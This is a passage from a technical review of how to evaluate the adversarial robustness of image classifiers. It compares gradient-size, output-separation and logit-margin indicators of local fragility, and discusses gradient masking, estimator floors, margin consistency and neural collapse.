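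The fault also appears in networks that nobody designed to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for images from voting ballots. After training, they often gave one of the two answers a probability of exactly 1, and two of the designs produced zero gradients during attacks. The study traced this to the limited precision of the arithmetic and overcame it by modifying one of AutoAttack's losses, which removes the effect of scale by dividing the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. No single loss is reliable in every case, though. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, the detector against adversarial examples kept 68% robust accuracy under the version of the attack that used this loss, but 3% under the version that used cross-entropy.

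FAB avoids the scale problem, but its results are not independent of every signal. Its first step computes the logit difference divided by the size of the gradient difference at the seed, and some proposed indicators are this same quantity. If the gradient at the seed misrepresents the boundary, both the indicator and FAB's first step are wrong. FAB may recover because it recomputes the gradient at each new point and can restart from random points, but the indicator cannot. Agreement with FAB is therefore weaker evidence for such an indicator than agreement with a tool that uses no gradients.

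Square Attack and multi-level splitting are such tools. According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. They add that this doesn't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients. Multi-level splitting partly overlaps with logit-based signals, since it uses logit differences to decide which points to keep. Both could be wrong where the logits don't indicate a nearby failure. A certificate doesn't depend on gradients at a point or on sampled logits, so it is the most independent check for networks small enough to verify.

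Changing the radius can also expose a failed attack. A larger region contains every smaller one around the same seed, so an attack's success rate should never fall as the radius grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that it did fall for one network. *Keep It Real* (2025), which tested defences that compress an image before classifying it, ran 400 steps of projected gradient descent at a very large radius. Every defence failed except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the study attributed to gradient masking. Passing this test is only moderate evidence that an attack works, because it can find the abundant failures in a huge region and still miss rare ones in a small region.

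### Floors, mixed groups and the choice of radius

Even when every attack works, the way measurements are handled can distort the comparison. Huang and colleagues estimated the failure share using Webb and colleagues' estimator, with a floor of −70 on the logarithm of that share, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹ if the logarithm is natural. Their plots show points clustered at the floor, and they say the correlation would be higher without it.

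That is plausible but not guaranteed. Suppose five regions have signal values of 1 to 5 and true log failure shares of −10, −30, −300, −100 and −75. The Pearson correlation is −0.27. A floor of −70 turns the last three values into −70, and the correlation becomes −0.89 because the floor hides variation that the signal doesn't explain. Lowering the floor takes more time. If each round lowers the share by a factor of ten, reaching e⁻⁷⁰ takes about 31 rounds, and reaching e⁻²⁵⁰, the limit Webb and colleagues used in one MNIST experiment, takes about 109. A faster remedy is to report the number of seeds at the floor and use AUROC with a cut-off above it, since the exact values below the cut-off then don't matter.

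Misclassified seeds can also inflate the correlation when robustness means agreement with the true label, because their failure shares are usually far higher than those of other seeds. Huang and colleagues say they selected their seeds at random from the test set. Their CIFAR-10 networks labelled 88.3% of that set correctly, so 1,000 random seeds would include about 117 misclassified ones.

An invented example shows how much a group of this size can affect the correlation. In it, 12% of the seeds are misclassified and have a log failure share of 0, while the rest average −30 with a standard deviation of 10. The signal is unrelated to the failure share within each group, but its average is two within-group standard deviations higher on the misclassified seeds. The correlation over all the seeds is 0.39, even though the signal only separates misclassified seeds from correctly classified ones.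 Computing the correlation on the correctly classified seeds alone removes the effect.

Differences between classes can also produce a correlation. If pictures of cats tend to be fragile and pictures of ships robust, a signal that only separates cats from ships will correlate with robustness. It would help a tester choose seeds, but no better than a list of average robustness by class, which the researcher could compute from the same measurements. Correlations within each class show whether the signal adds anything to that list.

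The radius can also be so large that every correctly labelled seed is fragile, which leaves nothing to predict. An ordinary network tested by Pintor and colleagues, for example, had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. In that case AUROC is undefined, and flagged seeds can't be easier to attack than random ones. If two seeds in a hundred are robust, AUROC is defined but depends almost entirely on how those two are ranked. Ngnawé and colleagues study only adversarially trained networks, partly because they consider input margins potentially meaningless on a network where every sample is vulnerable.

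A smaller radius may restore the contrast, and FAB makes it easy to look for one because a single run gives robust accuracy at every radius. The failure share may also vary between regions that all contain an adversarial example. Comparisons of gains should account for how often the attack succeeds on random seeds. If it succeeds on 60% of them, no signal can achieve a gain above 1.67, while at 5% the limit is 20. A gain of 1.5 is therefore close to the best possible at 60% but poor at 5%.

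## Gradient size and output separation at the test seed

Huang and colleagues propose two robustness indicators: the size of the input gradient at the seed, and the distance between the classifier's output for the seed and its nearest output for an image with a different label. Both use the class probabilities, which the network computes from its logits and which add up to 1.

### The two formulas

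Let f_i(x) be the probability of class i and y the seed's label. The prediction loss is the highest probability of any other class minus the probability of y:

J(x) = max f_i(x) − f_y(x), with the maximum running over all classes i other than y.

The loss is negative while the classifier gives the right label and reaches zero where the label changes. If the classifier gives the frog photograph probabilities of 0.7 for frog, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for cat, the loss is −0.5. The gradient indicator is the largest component of the input gradient of this loss, ignoring signs:

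S_grad = ‖∇J(x)‖_∞.

A large value means that changing some pixel moves the loss quickly, which suggests fragility. (For an L∞ region, where all the pixels can change at once, the sum of the components would be a better match than the largest one.)

The separation indicator is

S_sep = min ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖_∞, with the minimum running over images x̂ whose label differs from y.

Suppose the nearest such output belongs to a deer, with probabilities of 0.3 for frog, 0.6 for deer and 0.1 for cat. The separation is the largest difference between these probabilities and the frog's, which is 0.4. A small separation suggests fragility.

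Computing S_grad requires the network's weights and takes one run of the classifier and one backward pass per seed. S_sep requires only the output probabilities for the seed and for a set of comparison images, so a tester can compute it for a classifier that someone else operates, as long as the service returns those probabilities. The classifier runs once on each comparison image. Comparing the outputs for 10,000 seeds and 10,000 comparison images in ten classes then takes about a billion subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Adding comparison images can lower the minimum but not raise it, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same set.

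The definition requires the comparison images to have different labels but doesn't specify whether these are true labels or the classifier's own. If they are true labels, a single deer that the classifier confidently mistakes for a frog has almost the same output as every frog it confidently labels as a frog, so all those frogs get a separation near zero. Using the classifier's own labels for the comparison images avoids this problem.

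### Confidence inside the gradient

Because J is a difference of probabilities, its gradient depends on how confident the classifier is as well as on how quickly the logits change. The case of two classes shows this exactly. Let m be the logit margin at a correctly labelled seed and s the probability of the predicted class. Then

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) and J = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s.

The derivative of s with respect to m is s(1 − s), so the chain rule gives

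∇J = −2s(1 − s) ∇m.

S_grad is therefore 2s(1 − s) times the largest component of the logit-margin gradient. The factor 2s(1 − s) is 0.5 at the decision boundary, about 0.21 at a logit margin of 2, 0.013 at 5 and 0.00009 at 10. With more classes the formula is longer, but every term still shrinks towards zero as the probability of one class approaches 1.

A very confident classifier can therefore look stable when it isn't. For a seed with a margin of 10 to get the same score as a seed with a margin of 2, its logits must change about 2,300 times as fast. But if the logits are roughly linear, they only need to change five times as fast for the boundary to be equally close. The invented seeds below show this effect in a region of radius 0.03.

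| | Confident seed | Hesitant seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 10 | 2 |
| Fastest fall in the margin per unit of L∞ change | 1,000 | 20 |
| Estimated distance to the boundary | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Rate of fall times 2s(1 − s) | 0.09 | 4.2 |
| The same after dividing every logit by 10 | 39 | 0.99 |

The confident seed has an adversarial example well inside its region, and the hesitant seed has none. Yet S_grad is about 46 times higher at the hesitant seed, if the gradient is spread over the pixels in the same way at both. Dividing every logit by ten makes S_grad higher at the confident seed instead, although it doesn't move the decision boundaries.

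In general, multiplying the logits by a large enough number makes S_grad rank seeds by logit margin alone, and dividing them by a large enough number makes it rank seeds by slope alone. Where a network lies between these extremes depends on the scale its logits acquired in training. The scale can even change between two runs on the same image. *Random Logit Scaling* describes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random positive number at each query to mislead attackers who rely on confidence scores, so a tester who computed S_sep through it would get a different value each time.

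*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes a similar weakness in another proposed signal, a score based on the curvature of the loss in a network's last layer. Certain shifts to that layer can make the score arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Opazo removes the ambiguity by centring the layer's weights before computing the score. A tester using S_grad could similarly fix a scale for the logits, but this would not remove the confidence factor.

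Small gradients can have other causes. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025), a paper on choosing the order of training images, argues that gradients and losses both shrink when training reaches a flat part of the loss surface, and then become unreliable guides to an image's difficulty. It instead measures difficulty by comparing the loss at the image with the loss after a one-step attack, which requires running the classifier at a second point in the region. A small gradient means nearly the opposite in *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues' framework for generating tests and retraining on them. They compute the gradient at a generated test case, where a small value indicates that the loss has almost stopped rising and the search has converged.

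### Confidence inside the separation

S_sep doesn't involve the slope at all. For a correctly labelled seed, take any comparison image that the classifier assigns to another class o. At the seed, y is more probable than o, and at the comparison image o is at least as probable as y. Going from one output to the other, the probability of y must fall or the probability of o must rise by at least half of the seed's gap between them. It follows that

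S_sep ≥ ½ (highest probability − second-highest probability).

With two classes, if the comparison set includes an image on which the classifier is almost undecided, the separation is almost exactly s − 0.5, so it measures the classifier's confidence. The separation is nearly 0.5 for the confident seed in the table and about 0.38 for the hesitant one, so S_sep also ranks the two seeds in the wrong order. Dividing the logits by ten would not correct this, because with two classes the more confident seed stays more confident at every scale.

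Both indicators therefore rely on the assumption that confident trained classifiers are usually stable. The formulas don't guarantee this, so only measurement can show whether it is true.

### The 1,000-region study

Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five image collections: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). They computed both indicators for 1,000 random test images per collection and estimated the failure share of each region with Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting tool.

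Across ten networks and five collections, this comes to 50,000 estimates, which would take 35 days on one machine at one minute each. Webb and colleagues reported a few minutes per estimate for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The table gives the average absolute Pearson correlation and its standard deviation over the ten networks.

| Dataset (network) | Radius | Mislabelled test images | Gradient | Separation | p-value of the difference |
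|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet5) | 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.631 ± 0.025 | 0.564 ± 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| Fashion-MNIST (AlexNet) | 0.08 | 9.3% | 0.717 ± 0.109 | 0.789 ± 0.056 | 0.107 |
| SVHN (VGG11) | 0.03 | 5.1% | 0.747 ± 0.039 | 0.745 ± 0.030 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet20) | 0.03 | 11.7% | 0.603 ± 0.038 | 0.668 ± 0.065 | 0.0004 |
| CelebA (MobileNetV1) | 0.05 | 9.2% | 0.639 ± 0.073 | 0.728 ± 0.077 | 0.004 |

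Huang and colleagues find that seeds with larger gradients have more failures around them, as expected, and seeds with larger separations have fewer. They describe this as a positive correlation between the gradient and local robustness, and a negative one for the separation. The signs seem reversed because the horizontal axis of their scatter plots, which are logarithmic on both axes, shows log(1 − R), the logarithm of the failure share.

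The p-values come from paired t-tests of whether the average difference between each network's gradient and separation correlations could plausibly be zero. Separation is significantly better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and the gradient is significantly better on MNIST. All three results remain significant at a stricter threshold of 0.01, which allows for the five tests. On the other two datasets the difference is not significant, but this is not evidence that the indicators are equally good. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, separation leads by 0.07, but the gradient's correlation varies a lot between networks.

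Huang and colleagues conclude that both indicators correlate strongly with robustness and that separation is slightly better. The averages over the five collections, 0.70 for separation and 0.67 for the gradient, are consistent with this. But their conclusion omits the result on MNIST, where separation also falls below their threshold of 0.6 for a strong correlation.

Seeds that the classifier mislabels may partly explain why separation predicts failure share better than the gradient. If the classifier confidently calls a deer a frog, its output for that seed closely matches its outputs for many images labelled "frog". The seed's separation from images not labelled "deer" is then close to zero, which correctly suggests a high failure share. The gradient can be tiny at the same seed, wrongly suggesting a low failure share, because the factor 2s(1 − s) is tiny whenever the classifier is confident,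 whether or not it is right. Separation does better than the gradient on the three collections where networks mislabel 9% or more of the test images, and does no better on the two with fewer errors. Five collections that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause, but repeating the calculation using only correctly labelled seeds would test this explanation.

The study also doesn't compare the indicators with plain confidence. When Huang and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 seeds with DeepGini, a simple uncertainty score, the regions were no more fragile than random ones. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.67 for separation on the same collection, because S_sep is so closely tied to confidence that such a score should do nearly as well. Either separation contains something useful that DeepGini lacks, or the two experiments differ in a way that affects the comparison. Correlations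 for both scores on the same 1,000 regions would help settle this.

### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves unexplained

The square of a Pearson correlation is the proportion of the variance that a straight-line prediction explains. At a correlation of 0.7 this is 49%, so about half the variance in the log failure share remains unexplained. For the averages in the table, the explained proportion ranges from 32% to 62%.

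The remaining errors can be very large because the predictions are on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the natural logarithm of the failure share has a standard deviation of 10 across regions. If a signal has a correlation of 0.7 with that logarithm, the typical prediction error is still about 7.1, so the predicted share is too high or too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Such a prediction is too imprecise to report as the failure rate of a particular region.

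The same correlation can still be useful for ranking seeds. If the signal and the log failure share followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.7 would put about 75% of pairs of seeds in the right order. In a sample of 1,000 seeds, about 47 of the 100 ranked most fragile by the signal would be among the 100 that are actually most fragile, compared with about 10 in a random choice of 100. This would help a tester choose seeds to attack, but the list would miss more than half of the 100 most fragile regions.

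The real data are not jointly normal, partly because the estimator has a floor at −70, and this can weaken or strengthen the measured correlation. Excluding the regions at the floor would create another problem, because it would remove the most robust regions and narrow the range of the data.

The t-tests treat the ten networks as the sample, so they support conclusions about retraining the same design on the same data. They don't show which indicator would be better on a new collection or a different design. The networks were small image classifiers with designs published between 1998 and 2017, and the largest images measured 64 by 64 pixels. The study measured only failure shares, and the results could differ for input margins.

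### Later evidence on larger networks

Before the study, *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained groups of eight MNIST networks to have input gradients of a chosen size. A multi-step attack succeeded more often on the groups with larger gradients. This result compares different networks, so it doesn't show which regions of one network are fragile.

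In later work, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) do compare images within a network. They computed gradients for 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on each. They used the cross-entropy loss instead of J, and summed the absolute values of the gradient's components instead of taking the largest. The table shows four of their six networks. Swin-B is a more recent design than ResNet-50.

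| Network and training | Withstood ten-step attack | Withstood AutoAttack | Average gradient where the ten-step attack failed | Average gradient where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.25% | 0% | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B, standard | 2.77% | 0% | 546 | 3,983 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 39.98% | 34.96% | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 59.25% | 56.16% | 10.96 | 75.90 |

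On the ordinary ResNet-50, the ten-step attack failed on 25 images, whose average gradient was about 100,000 times smaller than the average for the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on all 25, so their regions were fragile despite the small gradients. The ten-step attack likely failed because the classifier was so confident on these images that the attack had almost no gradient to follow. Using that attack alone would have made the gradient look like an excellent indicator.

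The adversarially trained networks provide better evidence, because AutoAttack succeeded on only about 5% of the images where the ten-step attack failed for Swin-B, and 13% for ResNet-50. The gradient was roughly seven times larger where the ten-step attack succeeded. However, those successes must include images that the network mislabelled before any attack, because otherwise the two group averages wouldn't combine to give the reported overall average. These images make up 57% of the successes for Swin-B and 60% for ResNet-50. The cross-entropy gradient doesn't shrink when a network is confidently wrong, so mislabelled images could account for much of the difference. The table therefore doesn't show how well the gradient separates fragile from robust seeds among correctly labelled images.

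Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin network with a penalty on the gradient at unaltered images, without showing it any adversarial examples. It withstood AutoAttack on 51.6% of images at a radius of 4/255, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and none after ordinary training. This suggests that small gradients can contribute to robustness rather than merely result from it.

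The penalty worked much less well on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, an activation function whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. With a smooth activation function, the same design did almost as well under the penalty as under adversarial training. One possible reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly close to the seed, so its value at the seed may describe less of the surrounding region. A result from one kind of network may therefore not apply to the other.

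Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, provide partial support on CIFAR-10. They saved a ResNet-18 network after each pass through the training data and averaged the size of each image's loss gradient across the saved networks. They then sorted the images by this average and attacked them in batches, using 20 steps and a radius of about 0.003. The proportion that withstood the attack fell steadily as the average gradient rose, on both training and test images. On the test images, some of the decline may come from images the network misclassified even without an attack, since images that are hard to learn are also likely to be misclassified.

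This average differs from S_grad, and a tester who has only the finished network can't compute it. Ramesh and colleagues also treat the ranking as a property of the dataset, so they can compute it once with one network and reuse it for others. That saves computation when choosing training images, but a tester can't use another network's score to find a region that is fragile only in the network under test.

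## The gap between the two highest logits

The logit margin needs neither gradients nor comparison images. Unlike the separation indicator, it uses the logits before the network converts them to probabilities, so it keeps growing when the probability of the predicted class is already close to 1. But it does not measure slope, so it ranks the confident and hesitant seeds invented above in the wrong order, as the other two indicators do. How common such cases are depends on the network. Ngnawé and colleagues defined and measured the property that makes the logit margin reliable.

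### Distance in the last feature layer

A typical image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of a few hundred numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into logits. If z is the list of features for an image, the logit of class i is

f_i = w_i · z + b_i,

where the network learns the weights w_i and the constant b_i in training. Because this step is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, and the distance to it has an exact formula. For an image that the network assigns to class i, the distance from z to the boundary with class j is

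(f_i − f_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q,

where the norm in the denominator is again the dual of the one that measures distance. The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all the rival classes.

Suppose the logits are 9 for frog, 6 for deer and 5 for cat, and the frog's weights lie at a distance of 3 from the deer's and 8 from the cat's. The distance to the deer boundary is 3/3 = 1 and the distance to the cat boundary is 4/8 = 0.5, so the cat boundary is nearest even though deer has the second-highest logit. If all the weight lists were the same distance C apart, the nearest boundary would always be the one for the class with the second-highest logit. The feature margin would then be the logit margin divided by C, so both margins would rank images in the same order.

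The weights of real networks are not equally spaced, but this matters little. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated most of their comparisons with the exact feature margin, and the Kendall correlation with the input margin changed by 0.03 or less for all but one of the networks. The accuracy of the logit gap therefore depends less on the last layer than on whether distance in feature space reflects distance in pixels, which the formula does not address.

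### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the logit margin, d_out, puts inputs in the same order as the input margin, d_in. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate fragile inputs from robust ones at every radius. An input is fragile at radius r if its input margin is at most r. The logit margin separates the two groups at that radius if, for some threshold λ, the fragile inputs are exactly those with a logit margin of at most λ. The threshold can differ from one radius to another.

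To see that margin consistency is sufficient, take any finite set of inputs and any radius r.

1. Among the fragile inputs, pick the one with the largest input margin, and let λ be its logit margin.
2. Every other fragile input has an input margin no larger than that one's. By margin consistency, its logit margin is at most λ.
3. Every robust input has a larger input margin than the chosen one. By margin consistency, its logit margin is above λ.

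(If no input is fragile, any λ below the smallest logit margin will do.)

To show that the condition is necessary, suppose the two orders disagree about a pair of inputs, so that x₁ has a larger input margin than x₂ but not a larger logit margin.

1. Let r be the input margin of x₂, which makes x₂ fragile and x₁ robust.
2. A threshold that flags x₂ must be at least as high as the logit margin of x₂.
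3. It is then also at least as high as the logit margin of x₁, so it flags x₁ too, and no threshold separates them.

Strictly, the second half can fail when two inputs have the same input margin. If their logit margins differ, they violate the definition, but they are fragile at the same radii, so thresholds can still work.

The proof uses no facts about neural networks and would apply to any other score in place of the logit margin. The theorem is useful because it means a rank correlation can measure whether a threshold can work at every radius. A Kendall value of 1 corresponds to perfect margin consistency. All real networks fall short of 1, and the theorem doesn't cover them, so only an experiment can show how well a threshold works on them.

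### Results on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margins of their 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with the boundary distances found by FAB. They set no limit on the size of the change FAB could make, so that it would reach a boundary point for every test image. They also tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 changes, and five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images.

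| Networks | Norm and radius | Kendall | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| First exception, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Second exception, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
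| 5 on ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

On the 30 regular CIFAR networks, the logit margin puts between 84% and about 92% of pairs of images in the right order of robustness. If half of 10,000 images were fragile, a threshold that catches 95% of the fragile ones would miss 250 and wrongly flag between 600 and 1,650 robust images. This is a strong result for a signal that takes one run of the classifier, but because the margin misses some fragile images, it cannot certify that an image is robust. The results hold across several architectures, including residual networks and transformers.

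Random errors in FAB's distances would make the agreement in the table look somewhat worse than it is. The comparison also includes images that the networks mislabel, which may have the opposite effect. The CIFAR-10 networks mislabel 6% to 20% of the test images, and the CIFAR-100 networks 26% to 46%. Mislabelled images tend to lie close to a boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used a verifier on small networks and found much smaller robust distances around mislabelled images. On one MNIST network, the average was 0.006, compared with 0.023 for correctly labelled images. If mislabelled images also have small logit margins, the logit margin ranks them easily and might do less well on the correctly labelled ones.

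Differences between classes don't seem to explain the correlation. Ngnawé and colleagues found that it remained strong within every class on one strongly consistent CIFAR-10 network, though it varied a lot from class to class on a weakly consistent one. They also varied the radius on two networks, and the choice didn't seem to matter much between 2/255 and 16/255. Outside that range, nearly all the images fall into one group, so the comparison becomes uninformative.

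### The two exceptions

The first exception comes from a 2020 paper on training networks to have large input margins, and the second from a 2023 paper on controlling how the decision boundary moves during training. Ngnawé and colleagues describe both methods as margin maximization. They don't suggest that margin maximization caused the weak correlation, but there are hints that it might have. The 2020 method also produced the network with the lowest Kendall value of the ten L2 networks, 0.66. A method designed to reduce excessive margins produced the network with the highest value in the L2 group and one of the two that share the highest value on CIFAR-100. However, these are only a few networks, they also differ in other ways, and the L2 network from the 2020 method still has a high AUROC of 0.96.

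Three other explanations are easier to rule out. Accounting for unequal spacing of the weights by using the exact feature margin raises the Kendall values only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. Low robustness isn't the cause either, because the second exception withstands attack on 64% of the test images, more than most of the networks in the study, and across all the networks robust accuracy does not predict the strength of the correlation. The measured distances can't be mostly noise, since a small network trained to predict them from the same features reached Kendall values of 0.57 and 0.62. The features of both exceptions therefore contain information about the input margin that the logits don't preserve in a simple form.

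A tester can't recognise such an exception from its accuracy or its robust accuracy, and has to measure some regions to find out.

### Setting the threshold

The theorem guarantees that a perfectly consistent network has a threshold but doesn't give its value, which varies widely between networks. On CIFAR-10, the logit margin that detects 95% of fragile images at 8/255 ranges from 1.20 on one network to 11.04 on another. Both are ResNet-18 networks, so the same design trained differently can need a threshold nine times as high. An image with a logit margin of 5 would be classed as robust on the first network but fragile on the second.

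The scale of the logits is arbitrary. Rescaling them leaves the order of the images and the Kendall value unchanged, but it makes any fixed threshold wrong. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a study of 42 pretrained image networks, removes this scale before comparing networks by dividing the margin by the largest fall that a linear approximation predicts within the region. This requires a gradient as well as the logits.

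A tester can set the threshold for a single network by attacking a small random sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues used this approach to estimate robust accuracy. They measured input margins for 500 images, chose the logit threshold that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy, and then counted the correctly labelled images above that threshold in the whole test set. The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for strongly consistent networks and poor for the two exceptions. In most cases, 300 images were enough for an average error below two percentage points.

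### Why the order might carry over from pixels to features

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor. Take an image x and the nearest point x′ at which the label changes, and let h be the feature extractor. The hypothesis is that

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

with the same κ for every image. Under an isometry, the nearest boundary point in pixel space maps to the nearest boundary point in feature space. The input margin is then κ times the feature margin, and with equally spaced weights it is also proportional to the logit margin.

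No network can preserve every distance when it compresses 3,072 numbers into a few hundred, so Ngnawé and colleagues require it to preserve distances only for changes that move an image straight toward the boundary. They found that the input margin correlated with the distance between the features of an image and those of its adversarial example, and that this feature distance correlated with the logit margin. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a correlation is a much weaker relationship than scaling by a constant factor. The results also don't explain why adversarial training would produce such a map in most networks but not in the two exceptions.

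A more familiar idea, that robust networks simply change slowly, isn't enough. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a precise version of the link to the logit margin. For the label to change, the fall in the highest logit plus the rise in a rival's must be at least as large as the logit margin. That sum is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the whole change in the logits. If the logits are L-Lipschitz in the input, it follows that

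d_in ≥ d_out / (√2 L).

A large logit margin therefore guarantees a large input margin, but an image with a small logit margin can also have a large input margin, because the logits may change much more slowly around that image than L allows. Suppose √2 L = 10. Image A has a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 0.25, and image B has a logit margin of 1 and an input margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the inequality, which requires input margins of at least 0.2 and 0.1, even though A has the larger logit margin and the smaller input margin.

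Ranking images reliably by logit margin also requires an upper limit on the input margin. If the input margin is never more than d_out / ℓ for some constant ℓ, then any two images whose logit margins differ by more than a factor of √2 L / ℓ are in the right order. In the isometry case with equal spacing, the upper and lower limits coincide and every pair is in the right order. Training methods that only reduce the Lipschitz constant change only one of these limits, so they can make a network more robust without making its logit margin a better guide to the input margin.

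### Networks trained without adversarial examples

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, so their results may not apply to ordinary ones. At the usual radii, nearly every image is fragile on an ordinary network. Kalita and Singh attacked four ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and succeeded on 98% of images at 4/255 and nearly all at 8/255. Guessing that every image is fragile would almost always be right at these radii, so even a perfect signal could add little. The logit margin might still rank images by fragility at a smaller radius, but Ngnawé and colleagues provide no evidence either way.

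There is more evidence about mild changes that were not chosen to cause a failure. Using ordinary networks on several image collections, Kalita and Singh applied six such changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression, and counted how many left the label unchanged. The Spearman rank correlation between this count and the logit margin ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 and averaged 0.55. Spearman's coefficient is usually higher than Kendall's on the same data. The size of the change in the logits was almost unrelated to the margin, so the images that changed label were mostly those that already had small margins. The logit margin of an ordinary network is therefore a moderate guide to stability under everyday changes, and this stability is closer to the failure share than to the input margin.

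The link between small logit margins and fragility is also untested on networks that are still in training, although much of the margin's recent use is during training. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it attacks every training image, so several methods try to attack only the images that matter most. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) weights each image by the inverse of the absolute value of its logit margin, on the grounds that images with small margins are more vulnerable. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common measure for such choices. Both papers subtract the highest rival logit from the logit of the true class, not of the predicted class, so a misclassified image has a negative margin. The 2025 method ignores the sign, so it gives confidently misclassified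 images as little weight as confidently correct ones. These methods assume that small logit margins indicate fragility at every stage of training, but Ngnawé and colleagues measured this only on finished networks.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, the features of all the images in a class can converge on a single point, the class average. This is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, all images of frogs would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, even if their input margins differed, so the logit margin could not be a basis for ranking them.

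Collapse also pushes the weight lists towards a symmetrical arrangement, with every pair the same Euclidean distance apart. The equal-spacing assumption would then hold exactly for Euclidean distances, but the logit margin would carry no information about individual images. This is another reason not to treat equal spacing as evidence of margin consistency.

Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse completely and suggest that the remaining deviations from the class average contain the information about the boundary. They leave the effect of partial collapse on margin consistency for future work.

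In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) add training terms meant to prevent collapse in a classifier for microscope slides of lung cancer. They report Kendall values of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these values compare the logit margin with the feature margin, not with the input margin. This comparison tests only how evenly spaced the weights are, so it doesn't show that the classifier is margin-consistent or that the added terms preserved that property.

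### Shifted data and crafted inputs

Ngnawé and colleagues drew all their images from the same source as the training data. The evidence on other images comes from ordinary networks and mostly concerns wrong labels or mild changes, so it applies only indirectly. Kalita and Singh found that adding noise to CIFAR-10 images made networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. If noise inflates logit margins relative to input margins in the same way, a threshold set on clean images would flag too few fragile noisy images.

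Another of their experiments had the opposite result. They set a threshold based on how much the six mild changes moved the logits of clean images, and approved any image whose logit margin exceeded it. The rule approved at most 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with up to 3.3% of clean images, and none of the approved images changed label. In this case the shift made the rule more conservative, but it approved so few images that it is nearly useless.

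Crafted inputs raise a different problem, because the seed itself may be an adversarial example. The results of Ngnawé and colleagues for the FAB attack are only partly reassuring, because FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, so its adversarial examples lie almost on the boundary by design. On every network for which they report the figures, at least 99% of these examples had logit margins below the detection threshold, usually far below it. On the ResNet-18 with a threshold of 1.20, for example, 99% had margins of 0.01 or less.

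Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which widens the gap in favour of the wrong label. Kalita and Singh compared clean images with images attacked in this way at 8/255 on 14 ordinarily trained networks. The attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs, and the attacker did not need to know that anyone was using confidence as a signal. A score based on the six mild changes rated the clean image as more stable in 73% of pairs, so confidence and stability usually ranked the two images in opposite orders.

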